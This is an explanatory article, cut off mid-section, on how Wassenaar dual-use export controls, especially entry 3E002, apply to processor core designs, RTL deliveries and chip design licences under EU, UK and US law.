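# How the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use controls apply to processor designs and chip design licences

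## Processor designs as products, and how the Wassenaar lists work

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states on which weapons and dual-use products (civilian products with military uses) should require a government's permission to export. Most items on its lists are hardware, such as lasers, cameras, machine tools and chips. Some are information, and a handful of entries apply to the design of a processor, the part of a chip that carries out a program's instructions.

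Processor designs are a product in their own right. Arm, a British company whose instruction set nearly every smartphone uses, built its business on designing processors for other firms to manufacture. Its customers receive files, manuals and help from engineers, and providing any of these across a border can require permission even though no physical goods are shipped.

The word "licence" has two meanings here, and both can apply to the same sale. A design licence is a private contract that lets a customer use a firm's processor design or instruction set, normally for an upfront fee and a royalty on each chip. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item, or controlled information, to a foreign recipient, and it doesn't give the recipient any right to use the design. If a firm in Cambridge licenses a controlled design to a chip maker abroad, the contract sets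 out what the chip maker may do with the design, but the firm also needs the British government's permission to send it.

### What a design firm delivers

Chip makers seldom design every part of a chip themselves. They buy finished design blocks and combine them. One such block is a core, which is the design of one processor in a form that a chip maker can build into a larger chip. A phone chip might hold eight cores, alongside circuits for graphics, radio and memory.

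Every core follows an instruction set architecture, the specification of the commands a processor carries out. The specification fixes, for example, which pattern of bits means "add these two numbers and store the sum", and what happens when the sum is too large to fit. For a modern instruction set it runs to thousands of pages, but it does not describe a circuit. Two firms can work from the same specification and produce processors that run the same programs at very different speeds because their circuits differ.

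Design firms usually deliver the circuit as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which is text in a language such as Verilog. It describes what each register (a small store of bits) takes in at every tick of the chip's clock. For instance, the line `sum <= a + b` describes a circuit that adds two numbers and stores the result at the next tick. An engineer can read RTL, simulate it and change it. RTL is not tied to one factory, so the customer can decide later who will make the chip.

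A synthesis program then turns the RTL into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and the wires between them. If `a` and `b` are 64-bit numbers, the simplest adder has 64 one-bit stages of five gates each, so the single line of RTL becomes 320 gates. Fast cores use more elaborate adders with more gates. The netlist is specific to the gates that one manufacturing process offers, and it is much harder for a person to follow or alter than the RTL.

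Other programs give every gate a position and run the wires between them. The result is a physical layout, which describes the shapes in each layer of the chip. A factory uses it to make the masks for printing the chip. A layout works only for one process at one manufacturer. Engineers call a core in this form "hard" and a core in RTL "soft". Most cores are soft. A hard core suits a customer with no team for the physical work, and it reveals less than a soft core about how the designers got their result.

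Along with the circuit files, the design firm delivers integration manuals, scripts for the synthesis tools, and software models that let programmers start work before any chip exists. It also supplies test suites, which are programs with known correct results. Some check that a processor obeys its instruction set, and others check that the core still works inside the larger chip. The firm's engineers also answer questions, send corrections and help the customer reach the clock speed it wants. Help given only in a meeting or phone call can still fall under export control, because the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), like the Wassenaar lists, defines technology as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, whatever form the information takes.

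### What the customer has a licence for

Design licences differ mostly in how much of this material the customer receives. An architecture licence gives the customer the right to implement the instruction set with its own circuits. The customer receives the specification and conformity tests, and designs everything else. Apple and Qualcomm hold such licences from Arm and employ large teams to use them. Architecture licensing is expensive, and few firms choose it.

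A core licence gives the customer a finished processor design. The customer can set options the designers left open, such as the size of the cache (fast memory beside the processor), but the contract commonly forbids changes to the circuit. The customer designs the rest of the chip around the core. Amazon's Graviton server chips, for example, contain cores that Arm designed.

Arm and others also license larger subsystems, in which the design firm has already connected many cores to each other and to the circuits that link them with memory and other devices. Arm sells these as Compute Subsystems, and Microsoft based its 128-core Cobalt 100 server processor on one. The customer saves perhaps a year or more of engineering and receives a good deal more of the information that makes a server chip fast, since much of a large chip's performance depends on how its cores share data.

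The kind of design licence affects what there is to control. Under an architecture licence, the customer designs the circuit that gives the processor its speed, and the instruction set's owner may never see it. Under a licence for a core or a subsystem, the design firm sends the customer that circuit. The firm also sends corrections, new versions and engineering advice for years after the licence is signed, and each of these is a further transfer of information.

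### The Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from the Eastern bloc. A member that wanted to export a listed item to the bloc had to ask the others, and any of them could block the export. CoCom shut down in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is named after the Dutch town where it was negotiated, and the participating states adopted its founding document in July 1996.

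The new body was much looser and admitted former adversaries. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India and every EU member except Cyprus. China is not a participant, and neither are Taiwan and Israel, which both have large chip industries.

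The plenary, a meeting of all the participating states, governs the arrangement. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, it normally meets once a year, usually in December, and decides by consensus. A single state can therefore block a change to the lists. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that Russia has vetoed several additions and that a growing number of states and the EU have adopted those controls on their own.

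The participating states agree on the text of the lists by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to grant an export licence. The arrangement is not a treaty, so the lists bind no exporter until a state writes them into its own law, and a state that ignored them would be breaking a political commitment. The participants tell one another about certain transfers, but none can block another's sale, whereas a CoCom member could. Two states can therefore agree that an entry covers a processor core and still reach opposite decisions on an application to export it to the same customer.

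### How to read an entry number

The arrangement has one list for munitions and another for dual-use items. The dual-use list has nine numbered categories, and nearly all the entries on processors are in category 3 (electronics) or category 4 (computers). Within each category, a letter marks the kind of item.

| Letter | Kind of item | In category 3, electronics | In category 4, computers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
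| A | Equipment and components | 3A001, electronic components, including many chips | 4A003, digital computers |
| B | Equipment for testing, inspection and production | 3B001, machines for making semiconductors | No entries |
| C | Materials | 3C002, light-sensitive coatings for printing chips | No entries |
| D | Software | 3D001, software for developing or producing certain category 3 items | 4D001, software for developing or producing certain category 4 items |
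| E | Technology | 3E002, technology for processor cores | 4E001, technology for computers and their software |

The number 3E002 consists of category 3, the letter E for technology, and a serial number within that group. The same entry appears as 3.E.2. in the arrangement's own documents. Letters and figures after the serial number identify paragraphs within the entry. For example, 3A001 covers a wide range of components, while 3A001.a.5.a covers only fast analogue-to-digital converters. The numerical limits are usually in these paragraphs.

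The letter separates items that may be supplied together. A finished processor chip is hardware and belongs under A. The information needed to design or make that chip belongs under E, and a program that helps engineers design chips belongs under D. A firm that licenses cores would look first at E.

National lists keep this scheme and add to it. The EU and UK lists combine Wassenaar's entries with those of other groups that deal with missiles, nuclear equipment, chemicals and biological agents, and add a category 0 for nuclear items. The first of the three final digits shows an entry's source: 0 for Wassenaar, 1 for the missile group, 2 for the nuclear suppliers, and so on. The UK list also prints a code beneath each entry that originates in an international regime, with W for Wassenaar. In 2025, the EU added a "500 series" for controls that the regimes have not agreed on (Hogan Lovells,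 *EU updates dual-use control list*, 2025). A number such as 3A501 therefore indicates that the entry's authority comes from the EU and its members, and that a Wassenaar state outside the EU may have no equivalent.

### From a plenary decision to national law

The December 2024 revision shows how a change agreed in Vienna becomes a rule that binds exporters. The plenary chair's statement (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2024) reported that year's results on 5 December 2024. The new list has the same date, but it had no legal effect on any company that day.

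In the EU, the European Commission then updated Annex I, the list of controlled items in the EU's dual-use regulation. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) cites the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024 as a source, along with the latest missile and nuclear lists. The Commission adopted the new annex on 8 September 2025. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then had two months to object, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025), and the annex was published on 14 November. It took effect the next day, 345 days after the date on the Wassenaar list. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) describes the regulation as "directly applicable in all Member States", so no national parliament had to pass it. Exporters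 still apply to national authorities for licences.

The United Kingdom, where Arm has its headquarters, amends its own legislation and did so twice in the year after the plenary. The UK government's *NTE 2025/13* (2025) announced one set of regulations for 20 May 2025, and Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual use export control lists* (2025) describes another for 16 December. A change from December 2024 could thus have reached British exporters either well before their EU competitors or a month after them. The consolidated UK list of December 2025 includes both amendments but has no legal force, so a firm in doubt has to check the underlying legislation. For dual-use items in Great Britain, this is mainly a version of an older EU regulation that the UK kept after leaving the EU. Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation.

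The American counterpart is the Commerce Control List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, changes by issuing rules on no fixed schedule. The Bureau added the decisions of December 2022 to the list in October 2023, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement decisions* (2023). It had added the decisions of December 2021 in stages. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export regulations updated to reflect multilateral regime changes* describes a rule of August 2022, which covered, among other things, software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors (a structure that chip makers use in their most advanced processes), and a later rule that covered the rest. It is less clear when, or whether, the Bureau added the changes of December 2024, so an exporter cannot assume that they are on the American list just because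 they are on the EU's.

The Wassenaar content of the EU's 2025 list went out of date less than three weeks after the list took effect. The University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) records a new Wassenaar list on 5 December 2025. That list was still current at the start of December 2026. The plenary that produced it, held in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and dropped some temperature sensors and underwater lights that the states no longer thought militarily significant. The chair's statement mentions no change to processors or computers, but it gives only the highlights and could easily leave out a small amendment to an electronics entry.

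That revision has since been moving into EU and British law in much the same way. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported the Commission's update on 14 September 2026, and AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) gives 20 November 2026 as the day it took effect, 350 days after the Wassenaar list came out. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) gave notice in October of regulations to implement the 2025 changes. The government laid them before Parliament on 3 November and planned to bring them into force on 1 December, according to the later version of the notice in *November 11, 2026* (2026), from the compliance blog Mr. Sanctions.

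For most of any year, EU and British law does not yet include the latest changes to the Wassenaar list. A design firm checking whether it may send a core abroad needs the national text in force that day. The Wassenaar list mainly indicates what that text will probably contain next year. The participating states had scheduled their next plenary for December 2026, again in Vienna.

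## When a design counts as controlled technology

Whether a file or a phone call needs an export licence depends first on a few defined terms, which are almost identical in the Wassenaar list and the national lists that follow it. The wording here comes from the EU list of November 2025, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), and, where it differs, from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022). The published highlights of the latest Wassenaar revision mention no change to these terms.

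### The defined terms

Technology is the "specific information necessary" to develop, produce or use goods, and it takes the form of technical data or technical assistance. Technical data is recorded information, such as diagrams, models, algorithms, engineering designs, specifications and manuals. Technical assistance is help from people, such as training, consulting and working knowledge. The Wassenaar text does not include algorithms in its examples, but this makes little difference because the participating states have agreed that a list beginning "such as" is only illustrative.

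Development means every stage before serial production, including design research, prototypes, integration design and layouts. Production includes production engineering, manufacture, testing and quality assurance. For a chip, work on the RTL, netlist and layout is development, while processing wafers and testing the finished chips is production. A chip maker that integrates a licensed core into the design of a larger chip is still doing development. Use means operation, installation, maintenance, repair and similar work.

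The term "required" causes the most trouble. In the EU definition, it covers "only that portion" of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or extending a controlled performance level, characteristic or function. Different products may share the same required technology. The Wassenaar text says "exceeding" instead of "extending", as does the definition in the UK military list, which is part of the government's consolidated list. The difference seems unlikely to matter for any processor core. For example, if a core is already over the limit, a change that takes it from eight results per clock cycle to sixteen both extends and exceeds the controlled performance level.

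### The General Technology Note

The main technology entries for processors rely on the General Technology Note, a rule at the front of the list that applies across the categories.

The first sentence of Wassenaar's General Technology Note controls technology required for developing, producing or using listed goods "according to the provisions of" each category. (The American list has the same opening rule, which the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces.) So the note controls technology only where an entry also applies, and the entries differ in what they cover. Entry 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing listed electronics, but not for using them, while 4E001, the entry for computers, also covers use. Instructions for operating a listed chip therefore fall outside 3E001 without needing an exclusion.

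Under the second sentence, required technology remains controlled even when it can also be used in products that are not on the list. If a firm takes the floating-point unit (the circuit for arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts) out of a controlled core and puts it in a chip for washing machines, the unit's design can still need a licence. Otherwise, a firm could avoid the controls on almost any design by putting it in a harmless product.

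The note then exempts the minimum technology necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair goods that are uncontrolled or already authorised for export. A company with an export licence for a server can therefore send the operating manual too. The exemption is less useful to a design firm because its customers integrate a core into a new product rather than install a finished one, and integration design is on the list of development activities.

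The last sentence exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information necessary for patent applications. A core that customers receive under a confidentiality agreement is not in the public domain. Basic scientific research must aim mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles, so a university project to build a faster core for a sponsor would probably not qualify. The patent exemption covers only what an application needs to contain, not the engineering files behind the invention.

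### Two ways an entry can reach a design

Most technology entries are tied to listed hardware. *Technical Proposals*, a set of suggested additions to the EU list, describes it as a basic principle that listed goods have matching controls on the software and technology for developing or producing them. For electronics, the matching technology entry is 3E001, which generally covers the technology required to develop or produce a chip listed in 3A001.

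One paragraph of 3A001, for example, covers microprocessors rated to work above 125 °C, with an exception for chips for cars and trains. Suppose a firm makes a microcontroller for oil drilling, rated at 150 °C, and an ordinary version rated at 85 °C. The first chip survives the heat because of its transistors, layout and packaging, so information about these features is required technology. Both versions use the same RTL, so the firm has a good argument that the RTL is not required technology.

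Entry 3E002 covers technology for developing or producing a processor core with certain features, one of which is the ability to produce more than four 64-bit floating-point results per cycle. It can apply to a design even if no chip that uses the design is on the list. Unlike a temperature rating, the number of results per cycle is determined by the RTL, which specifies how many arithmetic units the core has and how the rest of the circuit feeds them. A customer who moves the core to a better manufacturing process may get a faster clock, but the number of results per cycle stays the same.

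The "required" test does not fit 3E002 neatly, because the General Technology Note refers to technology for listed goods, and a core is not one. The entry nonetheless covers technology "according to the General Technology Note". The neighbouring entries are worded differently. 3E004, on polishing silicon wafers, uses the word "required" itself, and 3E003, on various special devices, mentions neither the word nor the note. The natural reading is that the phrase in 3E002 brings in the "required" test, with the core's listed features taking the place of a hardware specification. Someone could argue instead that the phrase brings in only the note's exclusions, and that 3E002 covers all the technology for such a core. That reading seems weaker, because the "required" test is the main part of the note.

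### Which part of a core is "peculiarly responsible"?

The controlled performance in the example above is the number of results that the design allows in one cycle, not how fast programs run. A large core runs programs fast only if its circuits do all of these things well: fetch instructions, predict which way the program will branch, decode and schedule the instructions, do the arithmetic, and move data to and from the caches.

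On a narrow reading, the required technology is whatever takes the design over the limit: the arithmetic units, the connections that supply them with numbers, and the scheduling logic that can start enough operations at once. This reading leaves out the branch predictor, which matters a great deal to real programs but doesn't affect peak performance. The definition's wording supports the narrow reading, because it says "only that portion", and "peculiarly" would mean very little if every part of the core were responsible.

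A worked example in the American regulations supports the same reading. In it, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Techniques A, B and C alone can achieve no more than 399 MHz, and adding D and E raises the speed to 400 MHz. Only D and E count as "required", although nobody could make the product without A, B and C. The Wassenaar and EU definitions have no such example, so the American one is persuasive at most outside the United States.

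The broad reading is based on 3E002 naming a core rather than an arithmetic unit. An arithmetic unit produces nothing until it receives instructions and numbers, so the result also depends on the decoder and the data paths. Designers tune these parts together, so it may be artificial to single out some files as the ones that make the core fast. There is also a practical worry that a customer with everything except the arithmetic units has most of what it needs for a controlled core.

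The broad reading would require licences even for some cores under the limit. Suppose a firm sells two versions of a core. The smaller has one unit that completes four 64-bit additions per cycle, and the larger has two such units and completes eight, so only the larger is over the limit. Both use the same branch predictor, decoder and caches. If those parts are required technology for the larger core, they stay under control "even when applicable to non-controlled goods", and the firm needs a licence to send the smaller core too. The same would apply to any modest core that used a cache controller from a fast one. It seems unlikely that the states intended this.

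The narrow reading also has an odd result. The second arithmetic unit is a copy of the first, so a customer with the smaller core already has the RTL for both units. The customer lacks only the extra wiring and scheduling logic, which might be a few thousand lines in a design of several hundred thousand. In configurable RTL, the number of units may be a single setting. A firm that ships such RTL has delivered the larger core whatever number the customer chooses, unless it first removes the option.

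A complete core that is over the limit includes the required part on either reading, so the choice of reading matters only for partial deliveries. On the narrow reading, a correction to the branch predictor or a new cache controller needs no licence, but the arithmetic unit and its scheduling logic need one even if they are sent alone. Under that reading, the firm could also send the uncontrolled bulk of the core now and the rest once it has permission. On the broad reading, each of these deliveries needs a licence. The narrow reading fits the text better, but a firm that relies on it risks disagreement from its government, and an authority might well treat a series of partial deliveries as one export. A cautious firm would apply the classification of the whole core to everything specific to that core.

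### What moves in ordinary deliveries

The table assumes an unpublished core that is over a limit in 3E002, a British design firm and a customer abroad.

| What the firm provides | Does controlled technology move? | Words that decide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing datasheet | No | "Specific information necessary" |
| RTL for the whole core | Yes | "Development", "required" |
| Netlist | Yes | "Development", "required" |
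| Layout file | Yes | "Layouts", in the definition of development |
| Verification suite | Usually not | "Required" |
| Standard-cell library | Usually not | "Required" |
| Support call | Depends on what the engineer explains | "Technical assistance", "required" |
| Patent or architecture licence with no data | No | "Information" |

A datasheet may give the exact number of results per cycle, which can show that a design is over the limit, but it doesn't contain enough information to build the core.

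The definitions contain no exception for information that is hard to read, such as a netlist, and the customer can still make the core from it. The same is true of encrypted RTL, which some firms supply so that the customer's design tools can process it without the customer's engineers seeing it. A layout can also fall under the EU's 3E505, one of its 500-series controls, which covers technology for chips with gate-all-around transistors regardless of the chips' speed. A layout for a gate-all-around process is specific to that type of transistor, whereas RTL is normally independent of transistor type.

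A verification suite that checks conformity with an instruction set runs on slow cores as well as fast ones, so it can't be peculiarly responsible for speed. A test bench for the fast arithmetic unit is more likely to be controlled. Testing is part of both development and production, and if the test bench reproduces the unit's internal signals and timing, it discloses some of the design.

A standard-cell library is a set of ready-made gates from which the synthesis program builds the netlist. Fast and slow cores use the same gates. The EU text of 3E001 also excludes process design kits, which are the rules and models that a factory gives to chip designers, unless they include libraries implementing functions or technologies for chips in 3A001. A kit with ordinary gates should qualify for this exclusion, but one with a library of radiation-hardened cells might not. Entry 3E505 has a similar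 exclusion, but 3E002 has none, so for 3E002 the firm has to argue that the library is not "required" technology.

An engineer on a support call may well reveal what makes a core fast by explaining how its scheduler keeps all the arithmetic units busy, but not by telling the customer which option to change in a script. British rules add a condition for speech. According to the University of Cambridge's *Definitions*, a conversation counts as an export if someone reads out the technology in a document, or conveys it in a way that is substantially the same as handing the document over. This is narrower than the definition of technical assistance, which includes unwritten working knowledge.

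A bare patent licence transfers no technology. It permits the customer to use the patented invention, but the customer must already know how, and the patent itself is a public document. An architecture licence with no data attached also transfers no technology. The specification that architecture customers receive in practice usually leaves open how many instructions a core completes per cycle, so it is unlikely to be required technology, but unpublished advice on building a fast implementation could be. A firm that emails controlled RTL to a foreign company has exported it, even if the firm charges nothing, has no contract with the company and grants it no right to use the design.

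Sanctions can go further than the control lists. Since June 2023, the EU's sanctions on Russia have also banned licensing intellectual property rights related to the goods they cover.

### Is RTL software or technology?

RTL looks like computer code, and the lists have separate entries for software and technology. They define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into such a form. RTL partly fits this definition, because engineers compile it and run it on ordinary computers to simulate the circuit. But the customer wants it for making a chip, and the finished chip doesn't execute the RTL. In that use, RTL is a model or an engineering design, and the lists give both as examples of technical data.

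Entry 3D006 of the EU list provides an indirect clue. It covers software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, and a note to it defines RTL as "a design abstraction which models a synchronous digital circuit". The entry thus treats the design tool as the software and RTL as what the tool works on. However, the definition applies only to 3D006, and no regulator seems to have published guidance settling the question for cores.

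The closest Wassenaar guidance on RTL is a statement of understanding that places source code under software controls, or under both software and technology controls, depending on national practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2007) brought this understanding into the American rules. Britain's military list names source code as a form of technology. If RTL is source code, a state could apparently treat it as software alone. But Wassenaar defines source code as something that a programming system can turn into "equipment executable form", a phrase that fits a simulation of a core better than a layout.

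Whether RTL counts as software or technology decides whether it is controlled at all. Entry 3D001, on software for developing or producing listed electronics, starts at 3A001.b and so excludes the integrated circuits in 3A001.a. Category 3 also has no software entry to match 3E002. If RTL were only software, a firm could send a very fast core abroad without a licence under category 3, yet need one for a document explaining how the core's scheduler works. (Category 4 has an entry for software specially designed for developing powerful computers, but a core by itself is not a computer.) This odd result is the best argument for treating RTL as technology, and excluding RTL would also remove most of what 3E002 covers.

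Software and technology are also subject to different tests and exclusions. Most software entries apply to programs "specially designed" for a purpose, which is a test of the whole program, whereas the "required" test for technology can apply to just part of it. The General Software Note exempts software that shops sell from stock without restriction, if users can install it without much help. The General Technology Note has no such exception, so a core over the limit could need a licence even if anyone could buy it on a website.

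### Transfers without a shipment

The participating states have agreed that national law should permit controls on technology "irrespective of the way in which the transfer takes place", including at least transfers by electronic media, fax and telephone. Under a weaker accompanying statement, states are expected to control intangible technology only as far as their own legislation allows. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) calls such controls critical to the credibility of a national system.

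The UK has had the power since May 2004 to control technology transfers made by any means. The government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* explains that the controls apply to anyone in the UK and depend on where the technology is going, not on the recipient's nationality.

The destination is less obvious when people share a computer system. The law firm Fieldfisher, summarising the guidance, says that an employee who opens controlled technology while abroad needs a licence, even if they don't intend to show it to anyone. A company also needs a licence to give its own overseas offices access, and automatically forwarding email to a foreign address can cause an accidental export. Storing files on a foreign server is acceptable if only people in the UK can access them, for example because of end-to-end encryption. The University of Cambridge lists uploading to an overseas server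 as an export without that qualification, so its definition is stricter than the guidance as Fieldfisher describes it. For a design firm with engineers in several countries, access permissions on the RTL probably matter more than the location of the servers.

A customer can also use a design without receiving a copy. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a technology industry association, argued that letting people run hosted software over the internet is not an export, because the code stays where it is. It cited American advisory opinions and a British case study in support. By that reasoning, a firm could let a foreign customer run test programs on a simulated core without exporting the RTL. However, the argument is about software, and it doesn't cover anything the customer receives, such as a detailed trace of the core's internal signals, which could disclose a lot of the design.

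American rules also cover "access information", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as information that opens encrypted technology or software, such as passwords, decryption keys and network access codes. Someone who hands over a key, knowing that it will release controlled RTL without the necessary licence, needs the same permission as they would to send the RTL itself.

The United States also treats disclosing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Citizens, permanent residents and some protected groups, such as certain asylees, do not count as foreign persons. Under a control on software for analysing satellite and aerial imagery, for example, an employer could need a licence to release source code to the foreign programmer on a work visa who had written it, according to Law360.

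If a design firm in Texas would need a licence to send a core's RTL to China, it also needs one before it shows the files to a Chinese engineer on a work visa. If she worked in Cambridge, England, British controls would normally not require a licence, because the technology would stay in the UK. But if the RTL were also subject to American rules, showing it to her there would count as a re-export to China, and the firm could need a US licence.

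## The performance limits on processor core designs

Entry 3E002 sets three performance limits, and a core that exceeds any of them is controlled unless an exclusion applies. All three are based on how much arithmetic the design allows at one moment or in one clock cycle, so clock speed and the speed of real programs do not matter. The table follows the UK government's text of December 2025.

| Paragraph | What counts | Limit |
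| --- | --- | --- |
| 3E002.a | Simultaneous calculations on long rows of floating-point numbers, each number at least 32 bits | More than two |
| 3E002.b | Floating-point results of 64 bits or larger | More than four per cycle |
| 3E002.c | 16-bit fixed-point multiply-accumulate results | More than eight per cycle |

### Which processors the entry covers

The limits apply only to cores with an arithmetic logic unit that has an "access width of 32 bits or more". This unit is the circuit that adds, subtracts and compares whole numbers, and access width presumably means how many bits it takes in at once. The condition excludes the 8-bit and 16-bit microcontrollers in products such as remote controls, but few other cores. Even the Cortex-M0, one of Arm's smallest cores, is a 32-bit design, and current phone and server cores are 64-bit.

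The entry names three kinds of processor. A "microprocessor microcircuit" runs general-purpose instructions from memory outside the chip, a "microcomputer microcircuit" runs them from memory inside it, and a microcontroller is a small processor that controls a device. A note adds digital signal processors, which handle streams of measurements such as radio samples, and digital array processors, which apply one operation to many numbers. A firm is unlikely to avoid the entry by calling its product something else.

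It is less obvious whether to count results for each core or for the whole chip. The word "core" comes at the end of the list of processors and might apply only to "microcontroller", and the defined terms for the other two refer to integrated circuits. Each of the 128 Neoverse N2 cores in Microsoft's Cobalt 100, the server chip based on an Arm subsystem, completes at most four 64-bit multiply-adds per cycle. If a multiply-add counts as one result, each core is within the limit in paragraph b, but the whole chip can complete 512. Almost any multi-core design would cross the limit if it applied to whole chips. The limits make much more sense if each core is counted separately, and one of the entry's notes supports that reading by referring to "micro-processor cores".

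### Long vectors and the 32-element test

Paragraph a applies to a core with a "vector processor unit" that can perform more than two calculations on vectors at the same time. A vector is a row of numbers that a single instruction processes. A core whose registers each hold 64 numbers can add 64 pairs of numbers with one instruction, while an ordinary core needs 64. Many supercomputers used to work this way, including the Cray-1 of 1976, which had eight vector registers that each held 64 numbers of 64 bits.

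Almost every phone and laptop processor now has vector instructions too, but with far shorter registers. A technical note keeps these processors out of paragraph a by requiring registers of "at least 32 elements each". US officials explained in the Federal Register (2016) that this phrase would "separate short-vectors from traditional supercomputer vectors". Without this requirement, a core that can start four short vector calculations in one cycle would exceed the limit.

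The number 32 refers to the length of each register, measured in elements, not to the number of registers in the core (Arm's 64-bit cores also have 32). Each element must be at least 32 bits, because the same note describes vectors as arrays of "32-bit or larger numbers". A 256-bit register can hold 32 eight-bit numbers, but for this test it counts as holding only eight elements.

| Register length | 32-bit elements | 64-bit elements | Passes the 32-element test? |
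| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 bits | 4 | 2 | No |
| 256 bits | 8 | 4 | No |
| 512 bits | 16 | 8 | No |
| 1,024 bits | 32 | 16 | Yes, with 32-bit numbers |
| 2,048 bits | 64 | 32 | Yes |

Arm has two main families of vector instructions. According to Arm's *Matrix-matrix multiplication*, registers in the older family, Neon, are always 128 bits long, while the designer of each core chooses the length for the Scalable Vector Extension (SVE), from 128 to 2,048 bits. Arm's own server cores have short SVE registers, 256 bits in the Neoverse V1 and 128 bits in the V2, so neither core comes near 32 elements. A customer with an architecture licence could design a core with 1,024-bit registers, which would meet the 32-element threshold.

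The test excludes some powerful processors from paragraph a. Fujitsu's A64FX runs Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022, but its registers are only 512 bits long, so it has no "vector processor unit" in the entry's sense, though it far exceeds the limit in paragraph b. NEC's SX-Aurora processors, which still follow the older supercomputer style, exceed the limit in paragraph a because their registers hold 256 numbers of 64 bits and each core has three vector multiply-add units.

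RISC-V, an open instruction set, makes the test harder to apply because its vector instructions can treat up to eight registers as one. On a core with 128-bit registers, a group of eight holds exactly 32 numbers of 32 bits. The word "each" in the technical note suggests the group shouldn't count as one register, but the drafters may not have considered grouping.

The meaning of "calculations" is also somewhat unclear. Adding two vectors could count as one calculation or as one for each pair of numbers in them. If each pair counted, any processor with long registers that adds three or more pairs at once would exceed the limit, however modest it was otherwise. The first reading fits the wording better, because the entry refers to calculations on vectors, not on their elements. The question does not affect Arm's current cores, because their registers are too short under either reading.

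### Counting 64-bit results

Paragraph b most clearly separates Arm's server cores from one another. A technical note defines "floating-point" by reference to IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all processors follow. Numbers in the standard's usual 64-bit format have about 16 significant decimal digits, a precision that simulations in physics and engineering often need.

AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A core could perform thousands of operations on such numbers per cycle without adding to the count in paragraph b. These operations would also not count under paragraph a, which starts at 32 bits, and paragraph c covers only fixed-point numbers. This is one reason the United States uses a separate measure, total processing performance (TPP), for AI chips.

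A multiply-add typically takes about four cycles, but the core can start another one in the same circuit every cycle, as on an assembly line. The relevant number is how many results the core produces per cycle once the circuit is full. The University of Jena's *Microbenchmarks* similarly defines "execution throughput" as the maximum number of instructions per cycle when nothing has to wait for memory or for an earlier result. The words "designed to perform" in paragraph b point to this maximum, so a core over the limit stays over it even though real programs seldom keep all its circuits busy.

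The count is the number of vector pipes multiplied by how many 64-bit numbers each can process at a time. A vector pipe is a circuit that can start one vector instruction per cycle, and a 128-bit pipe processes two 64-bit numbers at a time. In its guide for programmers writing fast code for the Neoverse N2, Arm (2022) lists two 128-bit vector pipes. The N2 can therefore complete 2 × 2 = 4 multiply-adds per cycle. Arithmetic on one floating-point number at a time uses the same pipes, so it adds nothing to the total. Because a design must complete *more than* four to exceed the limit, the N2 is just within it.

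The V1 has two 256-bit pipes for SVE instructions, each of which processes four 64-bit numbers, so it completes eight multiply-adds per cycle. For Neon instructions, the same circuits act as four 128-bit pipes and also complete eight. The V2 has four 128-bit pipes for both families, so its total is eight as well (4 × 2). LLVM's *AArch64SchedNeoverseV2.td*, a description of the V2 that compiler developers wrote from Arm's guide to help their software order instructions efficiently, also lists four pipes. Arm's guides to the newer N3 (2024) and V3 (2024) show the same arrangement, with two pipes in the N3 and four in the V3.

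| Core | Vector pipes | Multiply-adds per cycle, 64-bit | Count if each is one result | Count if each is two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neoverse N2, N3 | 2 × 128 bits | 4 | 4, inside | 8, over |
| Neoverse V1 | 2 × 256 bits | 8 | 8, over | 16, over |
| Neoverse V2, V3 | 4 × 128 bits | 8 | 8, over | 16, over |

A matrix unit makes a processor's results per cycle harder to count. Arm's Scalable Matrix Extension adds instructions that multiply every number in one vector by every number in another and add the products to values stored in a two-dimensional array. With 512-bit vectors of 64-bit numbers, one such instruction performs 8 × 8 = 64 multiply-adds. A unit that finished one instruction per cycle would be far over the limit, while one that took 16 cycles per instruction would average exactly four multiply-adds per cycle. Support for 64-bit numbers is optional, and a unit without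 it would add nothing to the count. Several cores sometimes share one matrix unit, and the entry has no rule for dividing the unit's results among them.

### Whether a multiply-add is one result or two

A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single instruction. The entry doesn't state whether this counts as one result or two. If it counts as one, Arm's N cores are within the limit and its V cores exceed it. If it counts as two, both series exceed the limit, and a core with a single 128-bit pipe would produce exactly four results.

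The wording favours counting a fused multiply-add as one, because paragraph b counts "results" and a fused multiply-add delivers only one. "Fused" means that the processor doesn't round the product before the addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to work out 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. A machine with separate instructions rounds it to 5.61 and gets 0.01, whereas a machine with a fused instruction subtracts first and gets 0.0088, without ever producing the product as a separate result.

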